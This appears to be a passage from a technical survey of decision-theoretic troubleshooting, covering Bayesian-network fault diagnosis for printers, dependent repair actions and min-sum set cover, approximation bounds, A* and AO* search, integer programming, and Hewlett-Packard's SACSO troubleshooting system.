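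Testing became worthwhile again when the agent did all 64 tasks in a row and learned from each one. Four tests per machine then lowered the total cost from 8,500 to 8,069, although costs rose on 13 of the 24 machines. But an agent that treated all the fitting corrections as equally likely had a total cost of 7,960 without any tests, because it used the backup less often and so learned more from its ordinary work. The difference between 8,069 and 7,960 could be due to chance, but the experiment shows that the benefit of testing depends on how much the agent would learn without it.

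Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, considers an agent whose plan breaks partway through, for example because an airline cancels a flight. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up. In Tewari's mathematical model, repair is best when the damage is below a threshold, and making a new plan or giving up is best above it. The damage depends on how many later steps rely on the broken one. In a plan of 30 steps that each rely on the one before, a randomly chosen broken step affects 15.5 steps on average, including itself. If the steps are independent, it affects only itself. The threshold is higher when other people rely on the original plan, because a new plan usually changes more of it than a repair does.

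Diagnosing the damage is worth the cost only if the result could fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be slight or severe, and that repairing is better than replanning by 4 if it is slight and worse by 6 if it is severe. Without a diagnosis, the agent should replan, since repairing is worse by 1 on average. A diagnosis lets the agent repair when the damage is slight, which gains 4 half the time, so it is worth a cost of up to 2. If the damage is certain to be severe, a diagnosis is worth nothing. Tewari proved the general result and checked it on 3,000 randomly generated cases, but did not test it on working agents.

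### Printing locally as an experiment

In the printer model, too, some observations require preparation. An expert who cannot print over the network will often try to print locally, on a printer connected directly to the PC. This can't repair the fault, so it counts as a question, but the user has to change the PC's configuration to ask it. If the page prints, the user can rule out many problems with the PC itself. Otherwise, a fault in the PC becomes more likely. Breese and Heckerman compare this to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches to change their diet or work habits, to rule out allergies or stress.

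The experiment has four stages. The user changes the configuration, observes the result, changes the configuration back and then starts the repairs. Its expected cost is

cost of changing the configuration and restoring it + cost of the observation + Σ P(result) · ECR after that result.

The myopic rule compares this figure with the figures for plain questions and for repairs alone. The formula is simple, but its probabilities are harder to compute than those for a plain question because they combine evidence from two configurations.

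Suppose a software fault on the PC has a prior probability of 3 per cent, a bad network cable 1 per cent, and a network printer that is switched off 2 per cent. If printing over the network fails and we assume a single fault, these probabilities become 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The user then successfully prints a page locally, which rules out the software fault. The cable should now have probability 1/3 and the network printer 2/3.

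A Bayesian network with a single variable for the printer's output cannot produce this answer. The output was abnormal before the change and normal after it, but the variable can have only one value. If we replace the old value with the new one, we lose the evidence that anything was wrong, and the probabilities of the two network faults fall back to 1 and 2 per cent. If we keep the old value, we cannot enter the result of the experiment.

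### Two copies with shared mechanisms

Breese and Heckerman solve this problem with a persistence network, which uses the same before-and-after copies as the fuel-gauge example. The two copies share the variables that describe how each part responds to its causes, because changing a cause doesn't change the mechanism.

In the printing example, an icon on the PC's screen should turn grey when the network connection is down. Suppose the connection is down with probability 0.2. The icon works correctly with probability 0.90, is stuck on grey with probability 0.06, is stuck on normal with probability 0.03, and works backwards with probability 0.01. The icon is now grey. What is the probability that it will look normal once the user has made sure that the PC is connected?

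A grey icon can arise in three ways: the icon works and the connection is down (0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18), the icon is stuck on grey (0.06), or the icon works backwards and the connection is fine (0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008). The icon will look normal after the user restores the connection only in the first case, so the probability that it will look normal is 0.18 / 0.248, or about 73 per cent. If the two copies did not share the icon's mechanism, this probability would be 93 per cent, because the model would not use the grey icon as evidence that the icon might be stuck.

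To model a change of configuration, Breese and Heckerman keep a single copy of the components, such as the driver and the cable, because printing locally doesn't repair or damage them. They make a second copy of everything that depends on the components and the configuration, and connect both copies to the shared mechanisms. The troubleshooter enters the failed network print in the "before" copy, sets the "after" copy to local printing, and enters each possible result there in turn. Standard methods for Bayesian networks then give the probability of each result and the fault probabilities that would follow from it. Any other device settings must be the same in both copies, even if they are unknown.

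The number of possible mechanisms could make this impractical. As Heckerman and colleagues note, a variable with r states whose parents have q combinations of states can respond to them in r^q ways. A yes-or-no output with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible mechanisms. To avoid this, they assume that each cause affects the output separately, through its own intermediate variable. For a corrupt driver, this variable represents whether the corruption is enough to spoil the page. The output is abnormal if any of the intermediate variables is. The model then needs ten mechanism variables with two states each, instead of one with 2¹⁰²⁴ states. Their probabilities follow directly from the original network, so nobody has to estimate them separately.

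### Working with a single copy

Persistence networks contain many loops, which slow the calculations. For repairs, a single copy of the original network is enough if there is only one fault. Exactly one intermediate variable is then abnormal when the device fails, and repairing its cause makes the device work. The probability that a repair will succeed is therefore the probability that its intermediate variable is abnormal now, which can be calculated from the original network. Breese and Heckerman use these probabilities even when there might be several faults, and rescale them to add up to one. Heckerman and colleagues found that this worked well for the devices they had modelled, and add that their other approximations may cause substantial errors anyway.

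There is also a single-copy method for changes of configuration, but it discards more information. The troubleshooter sets the network to the new configuration, removes all the observations that the change may have affected, and enters each possible result, noting only which faults it proves or rules out. All other faults keep the probabilities they had before the experiment. For example, if a failed local print makes a driver fault much more likely without proving it, the method ignores that increase, although it does take account of a successful print that rules the fault out.

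The full method does not need much computation for a model of this size. For the printing network, the persistence network was about twice as large as the original and took about twice as long to update. The troubleshooter also has to update it once for every combination of a new setting and a possible result. Breese and Heckerman report that neither the larger network nor the repeated updates added significant computation in their examples.

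### What to do first when the printer fails

When the user reports that nothing has printed, the model gives the following expected times.

| Plan | Expected time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Repairs only, starting by checking that the network printer is on and online | 13.62 |
| Find out where the printer is, then repairs only | 13.71 |
| Print locally, then repairs only | 12.98 |

Asking about the printer's location is the best of the plain questions, but it takes slightly more time than it saves. If changing the configuration is not an option, the user should therefore start with the repairs.

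Printing locally works with probability 0.42. If it works, the user can concentrate on the network and its printer, and the expected repair time falls to 7.07 minutes. If it fails, which has probability 0.58, the failure suggests a fault in the driver or elsewhere on the PC, and the expected repair time is 13.83 minutes. The average is 0.42 × 7.07 + 0.58 × 13.83, which Breese and Heckerman give as 10.98 minutes. Changing the configuration and restoring it takes another 2 minutes, for a total of 12.98.

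All of the benefit comes from the case where the page prints. If it doesn't, the expected repair time is slightly longer than the original 13.62 minutes. The value of the experiment is 13.62 − 10.98 = 2.64 minutes, so it is worth doing only if the user can switch printers and switch back in less time than that. Someone who needs 3 minutes should check the network printer first.

### Simulated repairs and the Windows release

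Breese and Heckerman also simulated complete sessions with the printing model, using the same method as for the 1,000 cars. The average time to repair was 13.4 minutes when the planner could suggest configuration changes and 14.4 minutes when it could not, a saving of about 7 per cent. They argue that even a modest saving matters for a problem that occurs millions of times a year. Saving one minute on each of a million failures would save almost 17,000 hours in total.

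Both averages are higher than the corresponding first-step estimates of 12.98 and 13.62 minutes, possibly because the simulated devices could have several faults, while the estimates assume only one. As in the car experiment, the planner had the advantage of sharing its probabilities with the simulator. Breese and Heckerman don't report how many failures they simulated or how much the times varied, so it is hard to judge how precise the one-minute difference is.

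Microsoft released a version of the printing model, without the configuration changes, in its support kit for Windows 95. This program, the Enhanced Print Troubleshooter, gave users a list of recommended steps based on fault probabilities and costs. According to Microsoft's notes, it produced a new list after every answer. Breese and Heckerman say the program was well received, but give no figures for how much time it saved real users.

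In December 1996, Microsoft announced 12 "Troubleshooting Wizards" for its support website (Microsoft, 1996). By June 1998, the site offered several troubleshooters based on Bayesian networks, according to a message titled *Bayes net diagnostics in Windows 98* (Breese, 1998). Windows 98 itself included 15 more, for problems such as printing, fonts and networks.

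## Printer repairs that overlap, and why the greedy order can fail

Many printer repairs can fix more than one fault. Restarting the printer may clear a stuck print job or restore a lost network connection, and reinstalling the driver may replace a corrupt file or correct a wrong setting. When two repairs can fix the same fault, the actions are dependent, and the P-over-C rule no longer guarantees the sequence with the lowest expected cost.

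Ottosen shows this with four faults and three actions. Exactly one fault is present, every action costs 1, and each action always cures the faults marked in its row.

| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 | Chance of success at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | |
| A1 | cures | cures | | | 0.45 |
| A2 | | cures | cures | | 0.65 |
| A3 | | | cures | cures | 0.55 |

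Sorting the actions once, by their chance of success at the start, gives A2, A3, A1 and an expected cost of 1 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 1.55. But if A2 fails, faults 2 and 3 are ruled out. A1 then works with probability 4/7 and A3 with probability 3/7, so A1 should come next. The updating P-over-C rule is to recalculate the efficiencies after every failure and take the action with the highest one. This gives A2, A1, A3, with an expected cost of 1 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 1.50.

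Starting with A3 and then using A1 has a still lower expected cost, 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, because these two actions together cover all four faults. A2 has the best chance of working immediately, but if it fails, two possible faults remain and no single action can cure both.

### Where the sorting proof breaks

The comparison of two neighbouring actions from the proof for basic troubleshooting still works. Suppose A and B are neighbours in a sequence. Let a be the probability that all the actions before both of them fail and A would work, and let b be the same probability for B. A should come first when a / CA is greater than b / CB. So in an optimal sequence, no action is less efficient than the one right after it, when both are judged just before the first is tried.

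The next step of the proof fails when actions are dependent. With independent actions, a is the initial probability pA wherever A is in the sequence, so every action has one fixed number to sort by. With dependent actions, a changes according to which actions came earlier, so a sequence may not be optimal even if no swap of neighbours lowers its expected cost. In the sequence A2, A1, A3, swapping the first two actions raises the expected cost from 1.50 to 1.70, and swapping the last two raises it to 1.55. The cheapest sequence is the reverse, A3, A1, A2, and every series of neighbour swaps that leads there passes through more expensive orders.

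*Binary Integer Programming Solution for Troubleshooting with Dependent Actions* (Lín, 2017) gives an example in which the greedy rule fails with only two actions. Two faults are equally likely. A1 costs 4 and always cures fault 1. A2 costs 7, always cures fault 1, and cures fault 2 half the time. A1 has the higher efficiency, 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 against 0.75 / 7 ≈ 0.107, so the greedy order starts with A1 and has an expected cost of 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5. Starting with A2 costs only 7, because if A2 fails, fault 2 must be present and A1 cannot help. Both plans leave the device broken with probability 0.25. The comparison of neighbouring actions goes wrong here because it relies on the second action always following when the first one fails.

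### Min-sum set cover

Some of the difficulty remains even if all costs are equal, all faults are equally likely and every action always fixes the faults it addresses. The problem is then the same as min-sum set cover, a standard problem in combinatorial optimisation. Its input is a collection of elements and several sets of those elements. An element's score is the position of the first set that contains it, and the task is to order the sets so that the sum of the scores is as small as possible.

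Lín (2013) turns any problem of this kind into a troubleshooting problem as follows:

1. For each of the n elements, create a fault with probability 1/n.
2. For each set, create an action that costs 1, always cures the faults in that set, and cures no others.
3. Read an order of the sets as an order of the actions. If fault u is present, the session ends at the first action whose set contains u, and its total cost equals the position of that action.

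The expected cost of repair is therefore

ECR = (1/n) · Σ position of the first set containing u, summed over all elements u.

The factor 1/n is the same for every order, so the repair sequence with the lowest expected cost also gives the best order of the sets. For the same reason, any approximation guarantee for repair sequences also applies to orders of the sets.

Min-sum set cover minimises expected cost, whereas the better-known set cover problem asks for the smallest number of sets that include every element. An example in *Minimum Sum Set Cover* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) can be read as a device with eleven equally likely faults and seven actions, each costing 1. Two of the actions are enough to cure every fault. The first cures six faults and the second cures the other five, for an expected cost of (6 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 11 ≈ 1.45. A third action cures nine faults by itself. Starting with that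 one and using the other two for the remaining faults lowers the expected cost to (9 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 11 ≈ 1.27, so the smallest set of actions that cures every fault leaves out the most useful first step.

Zhang and Cao also build examples in which three actions can cure every fault, but the optimal sequence consists of n other actions, where n can be as large as we like. The number of faults must grow with n. If some k actions (with k at least 2) can cure all m faults, the optimal sequence has fewer than k · log₂ m actions, because each action in it cures at least a fraction 1/k of the faults that remain.

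### Why the updating rule is within a factor of 4

For min-sum set cover, the greedy method always takes the set with the most elements not yet covered. Feige, Lovász and Tetali prove in *Approximating Min Sum Set Cover* (2004) that the resulting sum is at most four times the minimum. The result was already implicit in a 1998 paper by Bar-Noy and colleagues on a different problem. Kaplan, Kushilevitz and Mansour (2005) studied how to choose which attributes of an input to observe, each at a cost, when computing a function of it. Lín points out that one of their theorems, which is more general, implies that the expected cost of the updating P-over-C rule is at most four times the optimum, even if the costs differ, some faults are likelier than others and the actions sometimes fail.

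The number 4 comes from a short geometric argument, adapted here from Szyfelbein (2026), *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines*, and simplified to one repairer. Let Ci be the cost of the i-th action in the updating rule's sequence, Ri the probability that the device is still broken just before that action, and Xi the probability that this action is the one that repairs the device. The expected cost of the sequence is the sum of Ri · Ci.

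The first part of the argument limits how quickly any other plan can make progress. At step i, the rule chooses the action that removes the most of the remaining probability Ri per unit of cost, at a rate of Xi / Ci. No other action has a higher rate, and no combination of actions does either, because overlaps can only reduce what they achieve together. Every plan, including the optimal one, must therefore spend at least

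hi = (Ri / 2) / (Xi / Ci) = Ri · Ci / (2 · Xi)

to deal with half of Ri. In the four-fault example, faults 1 and 4 remain after A2 has failed, with a total probability of 0.35, and the best action removes 0.20 of this at a cost of 1. Dealing with half of the 0.35 therefore costs at least 0.175 / 0.20 = 0.875 under any plan.

The second part uses a graph of the optimal plan. The faults lie along the horizontal axis in the order the plan cures them, and each has a width equal to its probability. The height above a fault is the total spent by the time the plan cures it. The graph never falls from left to right, and the area under it is the optimal expected cost.

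When the optimal plan has spent hi, at least Ri / 2 of the probability is still left, so the graph has a height of at least hi over the last Ri / 2 of its width. A column of height hi therefore fits under the graph between the points at distances Ri / 2 and Ri+1 / 2 from the right-hand end. The column is Xi / 2 wide, so its area is hi · Xi / 2 = Ri · Ci / 4. The columns for different steps do not overlap, and their total area is a quarter of the expected cost of the rule's sequence. Since they all fit under the graph, the rule's expected cost is at most four times the optimum. One factor of 2 comes from the height of the columns and the other from their width.

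The argument also covers unreliable actions if we split each fault into separate cases according to which actions would fix it, and treat each case as a fault with its own probability.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for dependent actions can improve on this guarantee of a factor of 4. Feige and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to approximate min-sum set cover within any factor below 4, and Lín's reduction extends this result to troubleshooting. The limit holds even when all the costs are equal, all the faults are equally likely and every action is reliable.

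### Restricted and extended versions

Limiting the amount of overlap can make the problem easy. Lín notes that Vomlelová and Vomlel used graph matching to solve a very restricted case, in which all costs are equal, all faults are equally likely, and each action reliably cures at most two faults. Each fault is a point in the graph, and each two-fault action is a line between two points. A matching is a set of lines that share no points, so its actions all cure different faults. The best plan starts with the actions in the largest possible matching, then deals with the remaining faults one at a time. Finding the largest matching takes roughly n√m steps for n actions and m faults.

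Finding the cheapest repair sequence is NP-hard even when each action can cure just three faults. The proof, as Ottosen and Jensen explain in *A∗ Wars* (2008), uses the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of triples can cover every element exactly once. If they can, some repair sequence cures three new faults at every step, and finding the cheapest sequence would reveal it.

Limiting the number of actions per fault helps less. If exactly two actions can cure each fault, Feige and colleagues guarantee a factor of 2 instead of 4, and Zhang and Cao give 16/9, about 1.78, as the best factor now known. They also cite a lower limit of 1.014. Its proof assumes that P is not equal to NP and that the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximation, is true. Zhang and Cao's algorithm finds an optimal sequence when all actions cost the same and all faults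 are equally likely. Its running time grows exponentially with the length of that sequence, so it is practical only if the sequence is short and few actions address each fault.

In one extension of the problem, an element counts as covered only after several of its sets have appeared, as if a fault needed more than one of its repairs. *A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover* (2026) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of 4.509 of the optimum. Szyfelbein considers several repair teams working at once, for example on a power grid where each diagnostic step tests several components, some of which other steps also test. The guarantee is then a factor of 6.33 if every team takes the same time over a given job, and 10.02 if the times differ. Guarantees weaken further when some actions must come before others. For a single repairer under such rules, Szyfelbein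 cites a factor that grows with the square root of the number of actions, so for 25 actions it would be five times the factor of 4.

### Searching for the cheapest order

A program has to search to find the true optimum. The A∗ algorithm, a general search method from the 1960s, is designed to do this without going through every possible set of failed actions. It keeps a list of partial sequences and, for each one, adds the expected cost of the actions chosen so far to a lower bound on the expected cost still to come. It always extends the partial sequence with the lowest total. When a complete sequence has the lowest total on the list, it must be optimal, because no other entry can lead to a sequence with a lower expected cost.

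Vomlelová and Vomlel proposed a lower bound on the expected cost of troubleshooting, which assumes that the repairer is told the fault for free. The repairer then needs only the actions that address that fault, sorted by their probability of curing it divided by their cost, highest first. Suppose two such actions cost 1 each and work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The second is needed only if the first fails, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The bound is the average of these costs over all the faults still possible, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point in the troubleshooting. It never exceeds the lowest achievable expected cost, because the repairer could always ignore the free information.

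In the four-fault example, curing a known fault always costs 1, so the bound is just the probability that the device is still broken. The search goes as follows:

1. The totals for the three possible first actions are 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 for A2, 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 for A3 and 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 for A1.
2. The algorithm extends A2. The total is 1.50 for A2, A1 and 1.55 for A2, A3.
3. The lowest total is now 1.45, so the algorithm extends A3. The sequence A3, A1 cures every fault and has a total of 1.45, while A3, A2 has a total of 1.65.
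4. A3, A1 is complete and has the lowest total, so the search ends without extending A1.

Ottosen and Jensen prove that, in models without questions, this total never decreases as a sequence grows. So when A∗ extends a sequence, it has already found the cheapest way to reach the state of knowledge that sequence leads to.

Comparing neighbouring actions can shorten the search further. If an action was more efficient than A just before A was performed, it cannot come straight after A in an optimal sequence. In the example, this rules out every sequence that starts with A1, because both other actions were more efficient at the start. It also rules out A3 followed by A2, and A2 followed by A3. Only the sequences (A2, A1, A3) and (A3, A1) remain.

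Ottosen tested these ideas on random models with as many faults as actions, where an action addressed 2 to 3.5 faults on average. The table gives some of the running times in seconds, on a 2.13 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory. With merging, the program treated sequences with the same failed actions as one state. The two versions with merging also discarded any sequence whose total cost was higher than that of the updating rule's solution.

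| Actions | Efficiency pruning | Merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.58 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 19.19 | 31.66 | 7.28 |
| 21 | 47.23 | 77.17 | 22.88 |
| 24 | out of memory | 646.28 | 96.02 |

Pruning made the merged search two to seven times faster, but search time still grew steeply, from under half a second for 15 actions to a minute and a half for 24. Ottosen also tried comparing three neighbours at a time. In a model with 19 actions, this avoided only 3,556 of about 41,000 extensions and made the program slower overall.

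In these models, the updating rule's expected cost was within 1 per cent of the optimum. Ottosen took this as a strong sign that someone could prove a good guarantee for a polynomial-time method. The hardness result rules out any guarantee better than a factor of 4 for dependent actions in general, so such a proof would have to rely on some special feature of the models. Random overlaps may also be much easier for the greedy rule than the worst cases are.

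### Splitting the actions into groups

Ottosen and Jensen found that A∗ was slower when the actions overlapped less, even though the problem is then closer to basic troubleshooting. With 20 actions and 20 faults, the search with pruning took about 11 seconds when each action addressed three faults on average, and 38 seconds when each addressed only one. Ottosen suggests that the known-fault bound may become less accurate as the overlap decreases.

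In 2004, Koca and Bilgiç proposed a way to exploit small overlaps. Their method links any two actions that can cure the same fault, and each connected group is a dependency set. As with independent actions, a failure in one set does not change how the actions in the other sets rank by efficiency. They therefore suggested finding the best sequence for each set separately and comparing the first actions of these sequences. The repairer performs the most efficient of these first actions, updates the probabilities if it fails, and repeats.

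Ottosen and Jensen built this into A∗ for groups of up to three actions. The running time fell from 28 seconds to 0.9 at an average of 1.5 faults per action, and from 39 seconds to 0.13 at an average of 1.3. With averages between 2 and 3, large groups were common and the method was often slower than ordinary pruning.

The 2008 paper presented the method as exact, but Ottosen later found a counterexample. Take five faults with probabilities 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50. As before, A1 cures faults 1 and 2, A2 cures faults 2 and 3, and A3 cures faults 3 and 4, each at a cost of 1. A fourth action, B, costs 2 and cures fault 5. B forms a group of its own. If the fault is known to be among the first four, the best sequence is A1, A3, with an expected cost of 1.5, compared with 1.6 for A2, A1, A3. The method therefore starts with A1, A3 or B, which all have an efficiency of 0.25, and every sequence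 it can produce costs 2.75. But the sequence A2, B, A1, A3 costs

1 + 0.70 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.70.

A2 is a poor start for its own group because it leaves two faults that need separate actions. When B is also available, the repairer can postpone those two actions until after B, when they are seldom needed. A2 also has the best chance of avoiding the cost of B. The best order within a group can therefore depend on what is outside it. In the 2008 tests, the method had missed the optimum very slightly in one or two of 21 models, and Ottosen and Jensen had attributed the differences to rounding errors. The method remains useful as an approximation.

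### Integer programming

Lín's 2017 paper replaces the specialised search with a binary integer program. This is a list of variables that can each be 0 or 1, a set of linear constraints, and a linear cost to minimise, which a general-purpose solver can handle. For reliable actions, the program has two kinds of variable. The variable dAB is 1 if A comes before B. The variable xFA is 1 if no action before A can cure fault F, so that the repairer has to pay for A when F is present. The expected cost is then

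Σ P(F) · CA · xFA, summed over all faults F and actions A.

The constraints ensure that the d variables describe a real order. For each pair of actions, exactly one comes first, and if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Another constraint links the two kinds of variable:

xFA ≥ 1 − Σ dBA, summed over all other actions B that can cure F.

If none of these actions comes before A, the right-hand side is 1, so xFA must be 1. Otherwise the right-hand side is 0 or less, and the solver sets xFA to 0 because that lowers the expected cost. For 20 reliable actions and 20 faults, the program needs 190 variables for the order and 400 for the costs. Unreliable actions need many more, because the chance that the repairer must pay for A then depends on which of the relevant actions have already failed. The number of variables then grows exponentially with the number of actions that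 address the same fault.

The problem can be simplified before the solver starts. A reliable action is unnecessary if another reliable action cures all the same faults and costs no more. Lín also proves that any two actions that share no faults with other actions keep their P-over-C order in every optimal sequence, even if dependent actions come between them, so sorting still determines their relative order.

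If the variables can also take values between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Its answer is a lower bound on the expected cost of repair. Lín compared this bound with the known-fault bound on nine models with 7 to 25 actions, eight from real troubleshooting problems and one artificial. With extra constraints to tighten it, the linear program's bound was between 56 and 97 per cent of the true minimum, while the known-fault bound was between 13 and 86 per cent. A good bound shows how close a greedy sequence is to the optimum without having to find the optimum. In one model, the linear program's bound alone proved that the greedy sequence cost at most 3.4 per cent more than the optimum. Lín gives no running times, so it is unclear whether the solver was faster than A∗.

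The updating P-over-C rule was optimal on six of the same nine models. On the other three, its expected cost was 0.6, 1.0 and 4.7 per cent above the minimum. In the model with the 4.7 per cent excess, all costs were equal and all faults equally likely, which suggests that it was the artificial one. A rule that chose the action with the greatest reduction in uncertainty per unit of cost was never better than the updating rule and was usually worse.

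Looking one step ahead removed most of the remaining error. For each possible next action, this method calculates the expected cost of taking that action and then following the updating rule to the end, and it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It was optimal in seven of the nine models and never more than 0.5 per cent above the minimum. In the four-fault example, the expected costs are 1.55 for A1, 1.50 for A2 and 1.45 for A3, so the method starts with A3 and finds the optimal sequence.

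## Hewlett-Packard's printer troubleshooter and the choice of questions

The software that Aalborg University and Hewlett-Packard developed to troubleshoot laser printers combines overlapping repairs with questions. According to Langseth and Jensen, the university's Research Unit for Decision Support Systems and the company's customer-support researchers worked together on the project, called SACSO (Systems for Automated Customer Support Operations). Their program, the Bayesian Automated Troubleshooting System (BATS), recommends one step at a time and chooses the next once the outcome is known.

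The program uses the usual network for a single fault. Its only arrows run from one variable for the cause of the problem to every action and every question, so once we know the cause, the outcome of one step carries no information about the outcome of another.

The assumption is not always realistic. Someone who cannot recognise a faint page may misjudge two test pages in the same way, and the program would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

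### A page that prints too light

One problem the project modelled was a page that comes out too light. The full model covers 22 faults, but Vomlelová and Vomlel give a simplified version with four: a toner distribution problem (probability 0.4), a defective toner cartridge (0.3), corrupted data on the way to the printer (0.2) and a wrong driver setting (0.1). The user can take the following steps.

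| Step | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, shake and reseat the toner | 5 | may cure a distribution problem |
| Try another toner | 15 | cures either toner fault 90 per cent of the time |
| Switch the power off and on | 1 | may clear corrupted data |
| Check whether the configuration page is also light | 2 | "yes" means a toner fault, "no" means one of the other two |

To complete the example, suppose that reseating the toner cures a distribution problem 75 per cent of the time, that switching the power off and on clears corrupted data half the time, and that a service call costs 50. Without the question, the best plan is to switch the power off and on, reseat the toner, try another toner and finally call for service. Its expected cost is

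1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.24 × 50 = 26.50.

If the user checks the configuration page first, the expected cost of the remaining steps is 16.43 after a "yes" and 34.33 after a "no". The total expected cost is 2 + 0.7 × 16.43 + 0.3 × 34.33 = 23.80, so asking the question reduces it by 2.70.

The user could also switch the power off and on first, since this is the most efficient repair, and check the page only if that fails. This plan costs 24.30. The power switch is cheap, but it works only one time in ten, and a "yes" to the question makes it unnecessary. Asking first is therefore the best choice, and a session could go like this:

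1. The user prints the configuration page, and it is also light. The probability of a distribution problem rises to 0.57 and that of a defective cartridge to 0.43.
2. Reseating the toner now has an efficiency of 0.43 / 5 ≈ 0.086, compared with 0.9 / 15 = 0.06 for another toner. The user reseats the toner, but the page is still light.
3. The probability of a distribution problem falls to 0.25 and that of a defective cartridge rises to 0.75. Another toner still has an efficiency of 0.06, while the service call has 1 / 50 = 0.02. The user tries another toner, which solves the problem 90 per cent of the time.

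A user whose configuration page looks normal would never touch the toner. The best plan would be to switch the printer off and on, then call for service if that failed.

### Asking now, later or never

The myopic rule compares asking a question now with never asking it. The project's method, described by Jensen and colleagues in *The SACSO Methodology for Troubleshooting Complex Systems* (2001), adds a second comparison. If asking now is better than never asking, the program also calculates the expected cost of performing the best action first and asking only if it fails. It recommends the question only if asking now still has the lower expected cost. This is a partial two-step look-ahead because it considers one particular pair of steps, not every possible pair.

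The three-fault device from Lín shows why the second comparison matters. The faults have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and each has its own reliable repair at a cost of 1. The question Q distinguishes fault 2 from fault 3. As before, assume that both answers are equally likely if fault 1 is present. If Q costs c, the three plans have the following expected costs.

| Plan | Expected cost | If c = 1 | If c = 0.2 |
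|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Ask Q first | 1.5 + c | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Perform A1, then ask Q if it fails | 1.5 + c/2 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

After A1 has failed, guessing between the other two repairs costs 1.5 on average, while asking the question and then performing the right repair costs c + 1, so the question is worth asking at that point only if c is less than 0.5.

At the start, asking Q is better than never asking it if c is below 0.25, so at a cost of 0.2 the myopic rule would begin with Q. But postponing Q is always better in this example, because trying A1 first makes Q unnecessary half the time. The second comparison leads to the right choice.

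The SACSO method also rates a question more highly if its answer may identify the fault, because the user can then go straight to the right repair. Neither refinement would solve the earlier example with a PC and a print server, in which two questions are worthless separately but valuable together. In that example, one answer does not come close to identifying the fault, and the look-ahead pairs a question only with an action, not with another question.

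### Finding the best strategy for comparison

The project needed optimal strategies to measure how much worse these shortcuts were. Vomlelová and Vomlel find them by treating the decision tree as an AND/OR graph. A choice between steps is an OR node, because a strategy needs only one of them. Each step is an AND node, because the strategy must include a plan for every possible outcome. Even with two of the actions and the question, the light-print problem has 40 strategies.

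A depth-first search follows one sequence of steps to its end, then backs up and tries the alternatives. If it stores the lowest expected cost for each state of knowledge, it solves each remaining problem only once and explores far fewer nodes.

| Model | Nodes without memory | Nodes with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actions, 2 questions | 5,060 | 374 |
| 9 actions, 3 questions | 130,328 | 4,354 |
| 12 actions, 3 questions | 476,191 | 16,881 |

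Memory reduces the work by a factor of 14 to 30 in these models, but the work still grows exponentially. Each extra action can double the number of states, because an action is either untried or has failed. Each extra yes-or-no question can triple it, because a question is either unasked or has one of two answers.

The search can also discard a step without exploring everything that might follow. It adds the step's cost to the expected cost of each outcome, using the exact figure for outcomes it has already solved and the known-fault lower bound for the others. If the total is no lower than the cost of the best plan found so far from the same state, it drops the step.

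For example, in the three-fault device, A1 and Q cost 1 each and A2 and A3 cost 5 each. Suppose the search has already found the plan that starts with A1 and asks Q if A1 fails, which costs 4 on average. A repairer who knew the fault would spend 1 half the time and 5 the other half, or 3 on average. Starting with Q therefore costs at least 1 + 3 = 4, and starting with A2 or A3 costs at least 6.75. No other first step can improve on 4, so the search ends.

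The lower bound is calculated as if the repairer already knew the fault, so it excludes the cost of questions. It was still usually close to the true minimum on nine models of laser-printer problems. Vomlelová and Vomlel measured the gap at every state in each decision tree and report an average of 10 per cent. The gap was 2.5 per cent in the best model but 43 and 45 per cent in two others, where the bound would allow much less pruning.

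AO∗ is a version of A∗ for AND/OR graphs. In a search without questions, a partial plan is a sequence with one open end. A question splits the plan into branches, so a partial strategy can have several open ends, and AO∗ must complete them all. It works as follows:

1. Use the lower bounds to find the partial strategy that looks cheapest.
2. Choose one of its open ends and calculate bounds for the steps that could come next.
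3. Pass the improved figures back up the graph, which may make a different strategy look cheapest.
4. Repeat until the cheapest-looking strategy has no open ends. It is then optimal, because no other strategy has a lower bound below its actual cost.

With the same costs, the first bounds are 3.5 for A1, 4 for Q and 6.75 for A2 and A3. A1 has the lowest bound, so AO∗ next evaluates the steps that could follow if A1 fails. At that point the bound is 6 for asking Q and 7.5 for A2 or A3, which raises the bound for starting with A1 to 1 + ½ × 6 = 4. The plan now has two unfinished branches, one for each answer to Q. Completing them with A2 and A3 leaves the expected cost at 4, and no other first step can have a lower expected cost.

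AO∗ can also give advice before it finishes searching. When the user asks for a recommendation, the program gives the first step of the strategy with the lowest estimated expected cost so far and stops considering other first steps. It continues to search while the user carries out the step, then discards the branches that the outcome rules out. The advice may not be optimal, but the user doesn't have to wait for a complete search.

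Vomlelová and Vomlel found that their exact methods were practical only for problems with fewer than 20 steps. A typical printer model has more than twice as many, so BATS has to rely on shortcuts.

### Nine printer models

Jensen and colleagues compared the program's strategies with optimal ones on nine models that experts had designed for laser printers. They found the optimal strategies using the depth-first search with memory. Vomlelová and Vomlel report that the expected costs of the program's strategies were very close to the minimum. The program could therefore recommend good steps for laser printers in real time, even though finding the best strategy is NP-hard.

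How much a program gains from asking questions depends on which questions are available. In the Windows printing model, even the best plain question took slightly more time to answer than it saved, but that question was only about where the printer was. The question in the light-print example costs less than half as much as reseating the toner, and it perfectly separates the faults into two groups that need different repairs.

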